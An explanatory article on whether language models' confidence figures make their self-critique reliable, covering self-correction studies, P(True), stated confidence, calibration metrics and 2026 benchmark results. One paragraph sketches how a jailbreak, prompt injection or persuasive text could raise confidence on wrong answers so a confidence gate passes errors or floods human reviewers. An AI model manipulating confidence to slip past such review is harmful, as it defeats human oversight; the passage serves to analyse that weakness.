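# Calibrated confidence in a language model's self-critique

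## What it means for a model's self-assessment to be calibrated

After a large language model answers a question, a user or a program can ask it to assess its own answer. Researchers call this self-critique. The model may give only a verdict, or it may also write a revised answer. Software often acts on the result automatically by keeping the original answer, replacing it with the revision, blocking the output or passing the case to a person.

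A verdict alone gives little information to software that uses a model's self-critique, so designers attach a confidence figure, usually a number between 0 and 1. The figures are calibrated if they match how often the claims are right, so that claims given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The idea comes from the study of forecasting and is older than language models. It is still an open question whether calibrated figures make self-critique more dependable in ordinary use, and whether any of the benefit remains when somebody is trying to mislead the model.

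### One exchange, three probabilities

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of the field, divides self-correction into three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and a refinement. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes complete transcripts of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, going through these stages on school arithmetic. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, the shop sells packs of four for $5.00, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. The model correctly calculated that two yogurts, half a pack, cost $2.50 a day, or $75 for the 30 days. When the researchers told it to review its answer and find problems, it replied that it had made a mistake. It reasoned that a pack lasts two days, so Terry needs 15 packs, but then multiplied 15 by $2.50, the cost of a day, instead of $5.00,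 the cost of a pack. When the researchers asked for an improved answer, the model gave $37.50.

In a contrasting transcript, the model revised its answer correctly after misidentifying its error. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. She has invited 16 people, and the bags cost $2 each. The model subtracted the four absentees and then multiplied the remaining twelve guests by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave nine bags and $18. In its critique, the model correctly said that it had made an error, but blamed the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which the question supplies. It then multiplied 16 by 0.75 to get twelve bags and the right answer of $24.

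Three probabilities are in play in these exchanges, and people who speak of "the model's confidence" often leave it unclear which they mean:

- **The answer is right.** For the yogurts it was, for the gift bags it was not.
- **The critique is right.** This can mean the verdict (there is an error) or the reasons (here is the error). The yogurt critique failed on both counts. The gift-bag critique had the verdict right and the reasons wrong.
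- **A revision will improve matters.** That requires a wrong answer to start with and a right one at the end.

A model can correctly reject its own answer and still fail to fix it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a small pilot in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems. The model rejected 59 solutions, of which 41 were wrong and 18 were right. It repaired only 9 of the 41 wrong solutions. In 23 cases it moved to a different wrong answer, and in the other 9 it repeated the old one. Overall, 69% of its rejections were correct, but only 15% led to a repair. These percentages may not carry over to other models, but in this pilot the reliability of the model's rejections was a poor guide to how often it would repair its answers.

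Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the accounting that ties these quantities together. A revision can leave a right answer right, leave a wrong one wrong, turn wrong into right (a helpful flip) or turn right into wrong (a harmful flip). Only the flips change accuracy. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

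change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

The formula implies that revision can lower a model's accuracy even when the model corrects a much larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its right ones. Zhang found that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, on a set of yes/no reading questions, corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. About 89% of its first answers were right, so it spoiled more answers than it corrected.

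The same reasoning applies to a single question. If an answer has probability p of being right, revising it raises the expected accuracy only when (1 − p) × R exceeds p × H. At p = 0.9, recovery (R) has to be more than nine times as likely as harm (H). Confidence in the answer therefore helps a system decide whether to revise, but it is not enough on its own. Confidence may be low because the question is too hard for the model, in which case a second attempt will probably fail too.

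### Where the number comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of confidence in medical consultation, sorts 27 ways of estimating a language model's confidence into three families, based on token probabilities, agreement among samples, and the confidence figure the model itself states.

**Token probabilities.** At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its probability can be used directly as the confidence. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the confidence. Computing these values doesn't require a second answer from the model,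 but it does require access to the probabilities, which a commercial service may withhold.

Token probabilities also apply to a string of tokens, whereas the user cares about a claim, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" make the same claim but compete with each other for probability, so each may have a low probability even when the claim is not in doubt. One way round this is to show the model its own answer and measure the probability it gives to the token "True", known as P(True). Token probabilities also depend on the surrounding text. When Kim and Kang scored identical answers in two settings, the average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

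One way to get a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. Kim and Kang's prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is right. For 952 − 55, a model might answer 897 with 61% confidence. In some set-ups the model writes a word such as "medium" and the researcher converts it to a number. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to state its confidence this way. The method works with any system that outputs text, and the number refers to the claim, however the model words it. But the model generates the number as text too, and nothing in that process guarantees that the number tracks accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or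 wrong.

**Agreement among samples.** Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. One can ask the question ten times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains that a confident model should give stable answers when asked repeatedly. Stable answers can still be wrong, because a model that has learned something false can repeat it on every run. The method also takes more computation than asking once, and for anything longer than a number or a name, someone has to decide which answers count as the same.

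These families of methods can be combined. In one set-up, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sampled several responses, grouped equivalent answers, took the largest group's answer as final, and averaged the confidence the model had stated for the responses in that group.

Any of these sources can provide any of the three probabilities. For example, a user can prompt the model to estimate how likely it is that the answer is right, that the critique is right, or that a second attempt will do better. The definitions below refer to answers, the usual case, but they also apply to critiques and revisions, with only the meaning of "right" changed.

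### Temperature scaling

Raw token probabilities are often too high across the board, and a correction with a single adjustable number can remove much of the error. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed the standard one. Take a set of questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. Divide every logit z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax, so that option k gets probability

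p(k) = exp(z(k) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

with the sum running over all the options. Then choose the T under which the known right answers are most probable overall, and use that T from then on. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities toward each other and a temperature below 1 pushes them apart. With two options, a T of 2.5 turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.71. The option with the largest logit stays on top whatever T is, so the model's choice of answer does not change and neither does its accuracy.

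Guo and colleagues tested this mostly on image classifiers. For one 110-layer network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, reported a similar result for language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, looked badly overconfident, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. They added that heavier training of this kind might distort the probabilities in ways no temperature could correct.

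A confidence figure that the model writes out has no logit to divide. The simplest substitute is histogram binning, which Guo and colleagues also tested. This method groups held-out answers by stated confidence, calculates the share of correct answers in each group, and replaces the stated figure with that share.

Every such method fits its correction on one set of inputs and applies it to another. This assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that both sets come from the same distribution. The assumption may be close enough to true for a system that receives roughly the same mix of questions over time, but there is no reason to expect it to hold when an attacker picks inputs because the system handles them badly.

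### Calibration and discrimination

Write c for the confidence attached to an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that, for every value p that the confidence takes,

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

Calibration describes groups of answers. It doesn't measure whether confidence differs between right and wrong answers, a separate property called discrimination. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) illustrates the difference with someone who gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person's discrimination is perfect, because a cut-off between 99% and 100% separates all the right answers from the wrong ones. Their calibration is terrible, because none of the answers they give with 99% confidence are right.

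Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They group answers by confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each group against the group's average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. The plain diagram does not show how many answers are in each group, so a point far from the diagonal may reflect only a handful of cases.

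Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. For each group b, take the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n(b) in the group out of n in all:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration. The error measured on the same data can vary somewhat with how the predictions are grouped. Guo and colleagues used 15 intervals of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions.

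The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1 / n) × Σ (c − Y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. Because the score squares the gap between stated confidence and the outcome, it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 0.9 confidence and 0.36 at 0.6. Perfect calibration does not bring the score to zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a decomposition from the 1970s, in which the score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a constant that depends only on the overall share of right answers. The Brier score therefore mixes calibration with discrimination, and a change in it does not show which of them changed.

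AUROC measures discrimination alone. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name from radar engineering.) Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(c(right) > c(wrong)) + ½ Pr(c(right) = c(wrong))

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and anything lower means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ordered, so recalibration that preserves their order does not change it. AUROC also varies with question difficulty, and psychologists have corrections for this based on signal-detection theory.

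The risk-coverage curve is the measure closest to how a system uses confidence. Suppose a system answers only when its confidence reaches some threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls. If confidence is informative, risk is low at small coverage and climbs toward the overall error rate as coverage approaches 100%, whereas uninformative confidence gives a flat curve.

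### Ten answers worked through

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives six of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the remaining four answers a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. Its overall accuracy is 60%.

In the 0.9 group, accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67, a gap of 0.23. In the 0.6 group, accuracy is 0.50, a gap of 0.10. Weighting the gaps by group size gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.18.

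For the Brier score, each of the four right answers at 0.9 adds 0.01, and each of the two wrong ones adds 0.81. Each of the two right answers at 0.6 adds 0.16, and each of the two wrong ones adds 0.36. The total is 2.70, and dividing by ten gives 0.27.

AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 8 pairs, the wrong answer does in 4, and the two tie in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (8 + 6) / 24, or 0.58.

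Another model could give the same ten answers but attach a confidence of 0.6 to each. Exactly 60% are right, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.24, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair ties. The first two scores are better than the previous model's, but the constant confidence is no help in finding the four errors. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy is always perfectly calibrated, even though it gives no information about which answers to doubt.

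The comparison also includes two other ways of assigning confidence to the same ten answers. The first applies histogram binning to the original model, replacing 0.9 with 0.67 and 0.6 with 0.50. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example fits the correction on the same answers used to evaluate it, which a real evaluation should not do. The second is the 100%-and-99% rule of Servajean and Servajean.

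| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for six (four right), 0.6 for four (two right) | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 for the first six, 0.50 for the other four | 0 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 1.00 for every right answer, 0.99 for every wrong one | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Binning removes all the calibration error but does not change AUROC. The bottom row has the worst ECE and Brier score, but it is the only row that would let a program pick out every mistake. A real model can come close to the constant row. If a small model gives 95% confidence for nearly everything, binning will make its confidence nearly constant, with an excellent ECE but no useful way to tell which answers are wrong.

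### What confidence would have to do

Confidence is usually used in a confidence gate, a rule that triggers a revision, a refusal or a human review whenever the confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate stops the four of the original ten answers that have a confidence of 0.6. Two of those four are wrong, and the other two errors pass with a confidence of 0.9, so the gate catches half the errors.

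If a person reviews the stopped answers, the gate may be worth using. If the model revises them itself, the outcome depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right ones it spoils. Suppose revision repairs 35% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, regardless of confidence. Revising the four stopped answers then gains 0.6 of an answer on average, while revising all ten would gain 1.1, so the gate does worse than no gate. If revision spoiled more right answers, the gate could do better than revising everything. A gate on revision should therefore outperform both keeping every first answer and accepting every revision, and Zhang argues for testing it against both. To do so, the confidence figure has to predict where revision helps, and neither a low ECE nor a high AUROC for the answers can establish that.

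An attacker might distort a model's confidence with a jailbreak (an input built to make the model produce what its developers trained it to refuse), a prompt injection (instructions planted in a web page or document for the model to read while it works for someone else), or just a persuasive paragraph in favour of a wrong answer. Suppose the attacker leaves all ten answers unchanged and only raises the confidence of the two wrong ones at 0.6 to 0.9. Accuracy is still 60%, but ECE rises from 0.18 to 0.40 and AUROC falls from 0.58 to 0.33, which means wrong answers now tend to get higher confidence than right ones. The gate stops two answers, both of them right, and passes all four errors. An attacker who wants to disrupt the system can instead push right answers below the threshold until the reviewers cannot keep up.

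When there is no attacker, a model's confidence makes its self-critique more reliable only if it separates right answers from wrong ones, or good revisions from bad ones, well enough that acting on it beats ignoring it. That separation may still fail on inputs an attacker selects for that purpose. Good scores on ordinary questions can't rule this out, because expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC are all averages over the inputs the tester chose.

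## Grading one's own answer with P(True) or a stated number

The best-known experiments on P(True) and stated confidence date from 2022 and 2023. The models they tested are out of date, but researchers still use the procedures and still disagree about which of the two numbers to trust.

### Reading off the probability of "True"

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) in 2022 on four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, missing words in short passages, and Python programming.

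After the model answers a question, the researchers put the question and answer into a new prompt, ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and take the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as P(True). The prompt does not identify the answer as the model's own.

Two results gave some reason to expect that a model could grade its own answers. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated. It was also well calibrated when it judged whether single options from existing tests were true or false, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes.

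The model's own answers were harder to grade. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt had no graded examples from the same task, but it was reasonably calibrated with twenty. The examples mostly corrected the overall level of the probabilities and improved AUROC much less. They also came from the same test as the questions, and a system facing unfamiliar inputs doesn't have such examples.

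One explanation is that a model's own mistakes are answers it rates as plausible, since it generated them. Consistent with this, answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to grade.

Self-grading improved with model size in almost every case. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general, and the margin grew as the models got larger. The Brier score can hide this trend. For example, the small models got nearly every programming problem wrong, so a P(True) near zero for every answer was enough for a very good score.

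### Showing the model its other samples

The model graded its answers even better when it could see other answers it had sampled. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed them all as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked the model to judge one of them. In their example, the question is "Who was the third president of the United States?" The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge Monroe.

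A single plausible answer is easy to accept. With a list of sampled answers, the model can compare them, which is closer to the lettered multiple-choice format that the models handled well. The model can also see which answers came up more than once, the same information used to measure agreement among samples. The benefit was large for short answers and smaller for programs and worked mathematics solutions, probably because two long solutions rarely match closely enough to count as a repeat.

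### Forecasting whether the model knows the answer

P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a forecast made before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model and trained it on trivia questions. For each question, they sampled 30 answers and checked them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled as known and 10 labelled as unknown, so the output learned to predict roughly the share of right answers.

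On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were very well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.864. On other kinds of task the results varied:

- **Arithmetic:** AUROC was 0.928, higher than on trivia, but the Brier score was a mediocre 0.194. Adding other tasks, including arithmetic, to the training cut it to 0.042. The trivia-trained forecasts had ranked the questions well but at the wrong level.
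- **Missing words:** AUROC was only 0.606 and the Brier score 0.431, far worse than answering 0.5 to everything. The model gave a low forecast to nearly every question.
- **School mathematics:** AUROC was 0.624. It rose to 0.752 after training on the other four tasks, with no school mathematics among them.

P(IK) also depended on material in the prompt. The model forecast an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The forecast rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Both correct and incorrect hints raised P(IK) on mathematics problems, though correct hints raised it more. Anyone who can add text to the prompt may therefore be able to change the forecast.

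P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what this particular model knows. The researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data, on questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on the questions only the other could. The second model showed a similar gap. So P(IK) reflects some self-knowledge, but not a lot.

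### Teaching a model to state its confidence, or just asking

Lin and colleagues, also in 2022, trained GPT-3 to write its confidence after each answer, using about 10,000 simple arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction. The target confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so it was too low for an easy question of a hard type, a flaw the researchers acknowledged.

They then tested the model on two unfamiliar sets. The first had questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208. GPT-3 was far more accurate here than in training, so its confidence needed to rise. The stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), against 0.374 for the answer's token probability and 0.337 for a version of P(True) trained on the same questions. The second set was multiplication and division, where accuracy had shifted little. Stated confidence did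 worst there, scoring 0.155, against 0.104 for token probability, 0.117 for the trained P(True) and 0.153 for a constant guess.

Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training. Lin and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already represented something about whether its answers were right, and that training mainly taught it to report this.

A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence without first training them to do so. They tested five assistants tuned on human feedback with trivia, science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Most of the assistants' developers did not disclose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by drawing ten answers and using the frequency of the most common one. Their comparison is therefore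 between stated confidence and agreement among samples.

The table gives their trivia results. The last two columns show the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage. This area is larger when the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but it also depends on the model's overall accuracy.

| Model | ECE, sample frequency | ECE, stated number | Area, sample frequency | Area, stated number |
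|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated numbers had the lower calibration error for all five models. They were worse at picking out the right answers for three of the five, including Llama-2, Meta's open model. Llama-2's Brier score also got worse, from 0.156 to 0.186 after temperature scaling. On the science questions, however, Claude 1's stated numbers had a higher calibration error than sample frequency, 0.265 against 0.216.

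Tian and colleagues estimated P(True) by sampling and tried it only on GPT-3.5. Its error on trivia was 0.164, worse than both alternatives. Stated confidence improved when the model was asked for it differently. On the science questions, asking GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each cut its error from 0.201 to 0.056. Like the list of brainstormed answers, this makes the model consider alternatives before it gives a number. Another method, which cut the error to 0.028, had the model pick a phrase such as "almost certain". The researchers then converted the phrase to a probability, using the accuracy of answers with that phrase on other questions.

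They attribute the poor sample frequencies to training on human feedback, which rewards a model for producing the preferred answer rather than for producing each answer as often as it is likely to be right. They compared Llama-2 before and after this training and found its probabilities less well calibrated afterward. They could not say why some models state their confidence so much better than others.

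### Contrary findings

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results. They asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, covering arithmetic, common sense, dates, law and ethics, and to state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated numbers were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC ranged from 0.513 to 0.627, so even GPT-4's confidence was only a weak guide to which answers were wrong.

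Better prompts often lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) without making the confidence scores more useful. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and gave every answer 100% confidence. Its ECE was only 0.064, but because every score was the same, the scores could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

Other signals did better. On GPT-3, token probabilities raised AUROC modestly, from 0.522 to 0.605. On GPT-3.5, agreement among five samples raised it from 0.548 to 0.927 on school mathematics, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law.

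The two 2023 papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Tian and colleagues mostly claim that stated numbers are better calibrated on factual questions, and in their own results those numbers often failed to improve the ranking of answers. Xiong and colleagues found the ranking poor on tasks weighted towards reasoning and professional knowledge. Details of the protocol can also change which method performs best.

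### Generating an answer is not the same as believing it

In the position paper *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue that the two kinds of number should not be expected to agree, because the probability that a model generates an answer is a different quantity from the probability that the answer is true.

Their example is a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that continues ordinary text about coin tosses will produce "heads" as often as such text does, which may have little to do with this coin. A model asked to predict the next toss should answer "heads" every time, because any other policy is right less often. Its probability of generating "heads" is then correctly 100%. Only a model asked for the chance of heads should answer 70%.

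The same applies to factual questions. If a model's best guess at someone's date of birth has a 60% chance of being right, the model maximises accuracy by always giving that date. Its generation probability for the date is then 100%, so anyone who reads that probability as confidence will find the model overconfident by 40 points. Wagner and Abend call this reading a category error, and they expect the mismatch wherever developers train models to give the best response. On this view, we should expect the result that Tian and colleagues found.

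The argument is convincing about the level of generation probabilities but less relevant to how they rank answers. A generation probability can be far too high and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as it was for Llama-2. The argument also applies less clearly to P(True) in a plain text predictor. Such a model learns to match how often tokens occur, so after twenty graded examples there is some reason to expect its probability for "True" to match the share of true answers. Once developers train the model to give the best verdict, P(True) has the same problem as the probability of any other generated answer.

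Wagner and Abend concede that a model's stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they argue that training can improve them without making the model less decisive in its answers.

### Figures for 2026 models

Stated confidence has improved a great deal in the strongest models. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026) reports accuracy, Brier score and ECE for a range of models. The fourth column of the table below, added for comparison, shows the Brier score a model would get by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If the model's actual score is lower, its stated numbers contain information about individual answers.

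| Model | Accuracy | Brier | Brier of a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.827 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 0.766 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

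The top three beat the constant by a wide margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 do not beat it, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does much worse, although it is from the same generation as one of the top three. A human tester had the best ECE.

High confidence is more reliable in some settings than in others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that no model it tested was well calibrated. But when GPT-5.2 chose the highest confidence level, its calibration error was 0.008.

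GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, did much worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of question answering by AI agents. In the "clean" condition, it gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. Their confidence averaged 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. In the "buried" condition, it gave 118 answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and about 22 were wrong. Another five had a confidence between 60 and 89, and four of those were wrong. A confidence threshold of 90 would have caught those four errors but missed the other 22 or so. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider spread of confidence scores.

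Small models still rate most of their answers at the top of the confidence scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683 for stated numbers, and even that modest signal came from the 3% to 13% of responses rated lower.

P(True) has performed poorly in recent tests. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) measured its AUROC at 0.51 to 0.61 on three models answering questions about tables. For Google's Gemini, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.507, compared with 0.812 for the model's stated confidence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on science questions and found that P(True) had a somewhat better Brier score (0.360) than the answer's average token likelihood (0.427). Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence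 of 0.5 would get.

Agreement among samples remains useful, especially when combined with stated confidence. For reasoning models on mathematics, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81 for stated confidence, depending on the number of samples, and 0.71 to 0.79 for agreement. Using both gave 0.84 to 0.88.

### Guessing and declining to answer

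*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A model may answer or decline. Among the questions a model does not answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly is what the firm calls its "hallucination rate". These widely quoted rates do not measure calibration, although they look like evidence on it.

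Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Comparisons with earlier scores need care, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

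The test measures abstention, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as measuring "knowledge calibration". The model states no probability that could be compared with how often it is right. A model that declines to answer almost everything gets a very low rate. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 67% of answers right.

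A perfectly calibrated model can have the worst possible hallucination rate. The benchmark's main index, as Artificial Analysis defines it, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it adds 2p − 1 points on average, so a model maximises its expected score by answering whenever p is above 0.5. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answers them all, it will get about 40 wrong and decline none, which gives it an index of about +20 and a hallucination rate of 100%.

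## How the choice of measure changes the result

A model that answers most questions correctly can seem to know its own limits. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked each model whether it knew the answer. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its actual performance on 90.71% of the questions, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 84.66% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 81.87%. But Gemini got 92.68% of the trivia questions right, so it would have matched even more often by saying yes every time. On a second score, which gives no credit for a general tendency to say yes, Gemini came last with 0.68, against 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude.

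### Why easy questions flatter a model

Expected calibration error (ECE) has a related weakness in that it can change with the difficulty of the test even when the model's confidence stays the same. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero on a test where it gets 90% right, and 0.3 on a harder test where it gets 60% right.

AUROC ignores the general level of confidence but still depends on how well the person or model does the task, according to *The future of metacognition research*, a review of how psychologists measure people's knowledge of their own performance. Signal detection theory explains this dependence.

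Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. The theory treats the evidence in each sentence as a single number. The numbers for spoken and written sentences form two overlapping bell curves, with the written ones higher on average. The model answers "written" when the number is above a cut-off, and its confidence should depend on the number's distance from that cut-off. On a hard task, the curves nearly coincide, so wrong answers are almost as far from the cut-off as right ones. On an easy task, most right answers are far from the cut-off and the few wrong ones are close to it. Confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones better on the easy task, even if the model makes perfect use of its evidence on both.

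The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity on the task, written d' and pronounced "d-prime". To estimate it, researchers need the hit rate H (the share of written sentences that the model labels "written") and the false-alarm rate F (the share of spoken sentences that it labels "written"). If z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

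d' = z(H) − z(F)

A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d' of about 2. If the model leans toward "written" and the rates rise to 93% and 31%, d' is still about 2, but accuracy on an even mix of sentences falls from 84% to 81%.

The table shows what the theory predicts for a model that has no such leaning and uses all its evidence when it rates its confidence.

| d' | Accuracy | AUROC |
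|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Meta-d' runs this calculation backwards. Researchers take the confidence ratings a model actually gave and ask what d' an ideal rater would need to produce them. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 but an AUROC of only 0.66. Its confidence is no more informative than the ideal ratings of a model with a d' of 1, so its meta-d' is 1. Dividing by the real d' gives the ratio, often called metacognitive efficiency:

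M = meta-d' / d'

In this case M is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings capture all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that they miss some of it. The ratio can also exceed 1. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) interprets this as confidence based on information beyond what produced the answer.

### The ratio on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models decided whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether somebody had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each estimate used at least 10,000 sentences.

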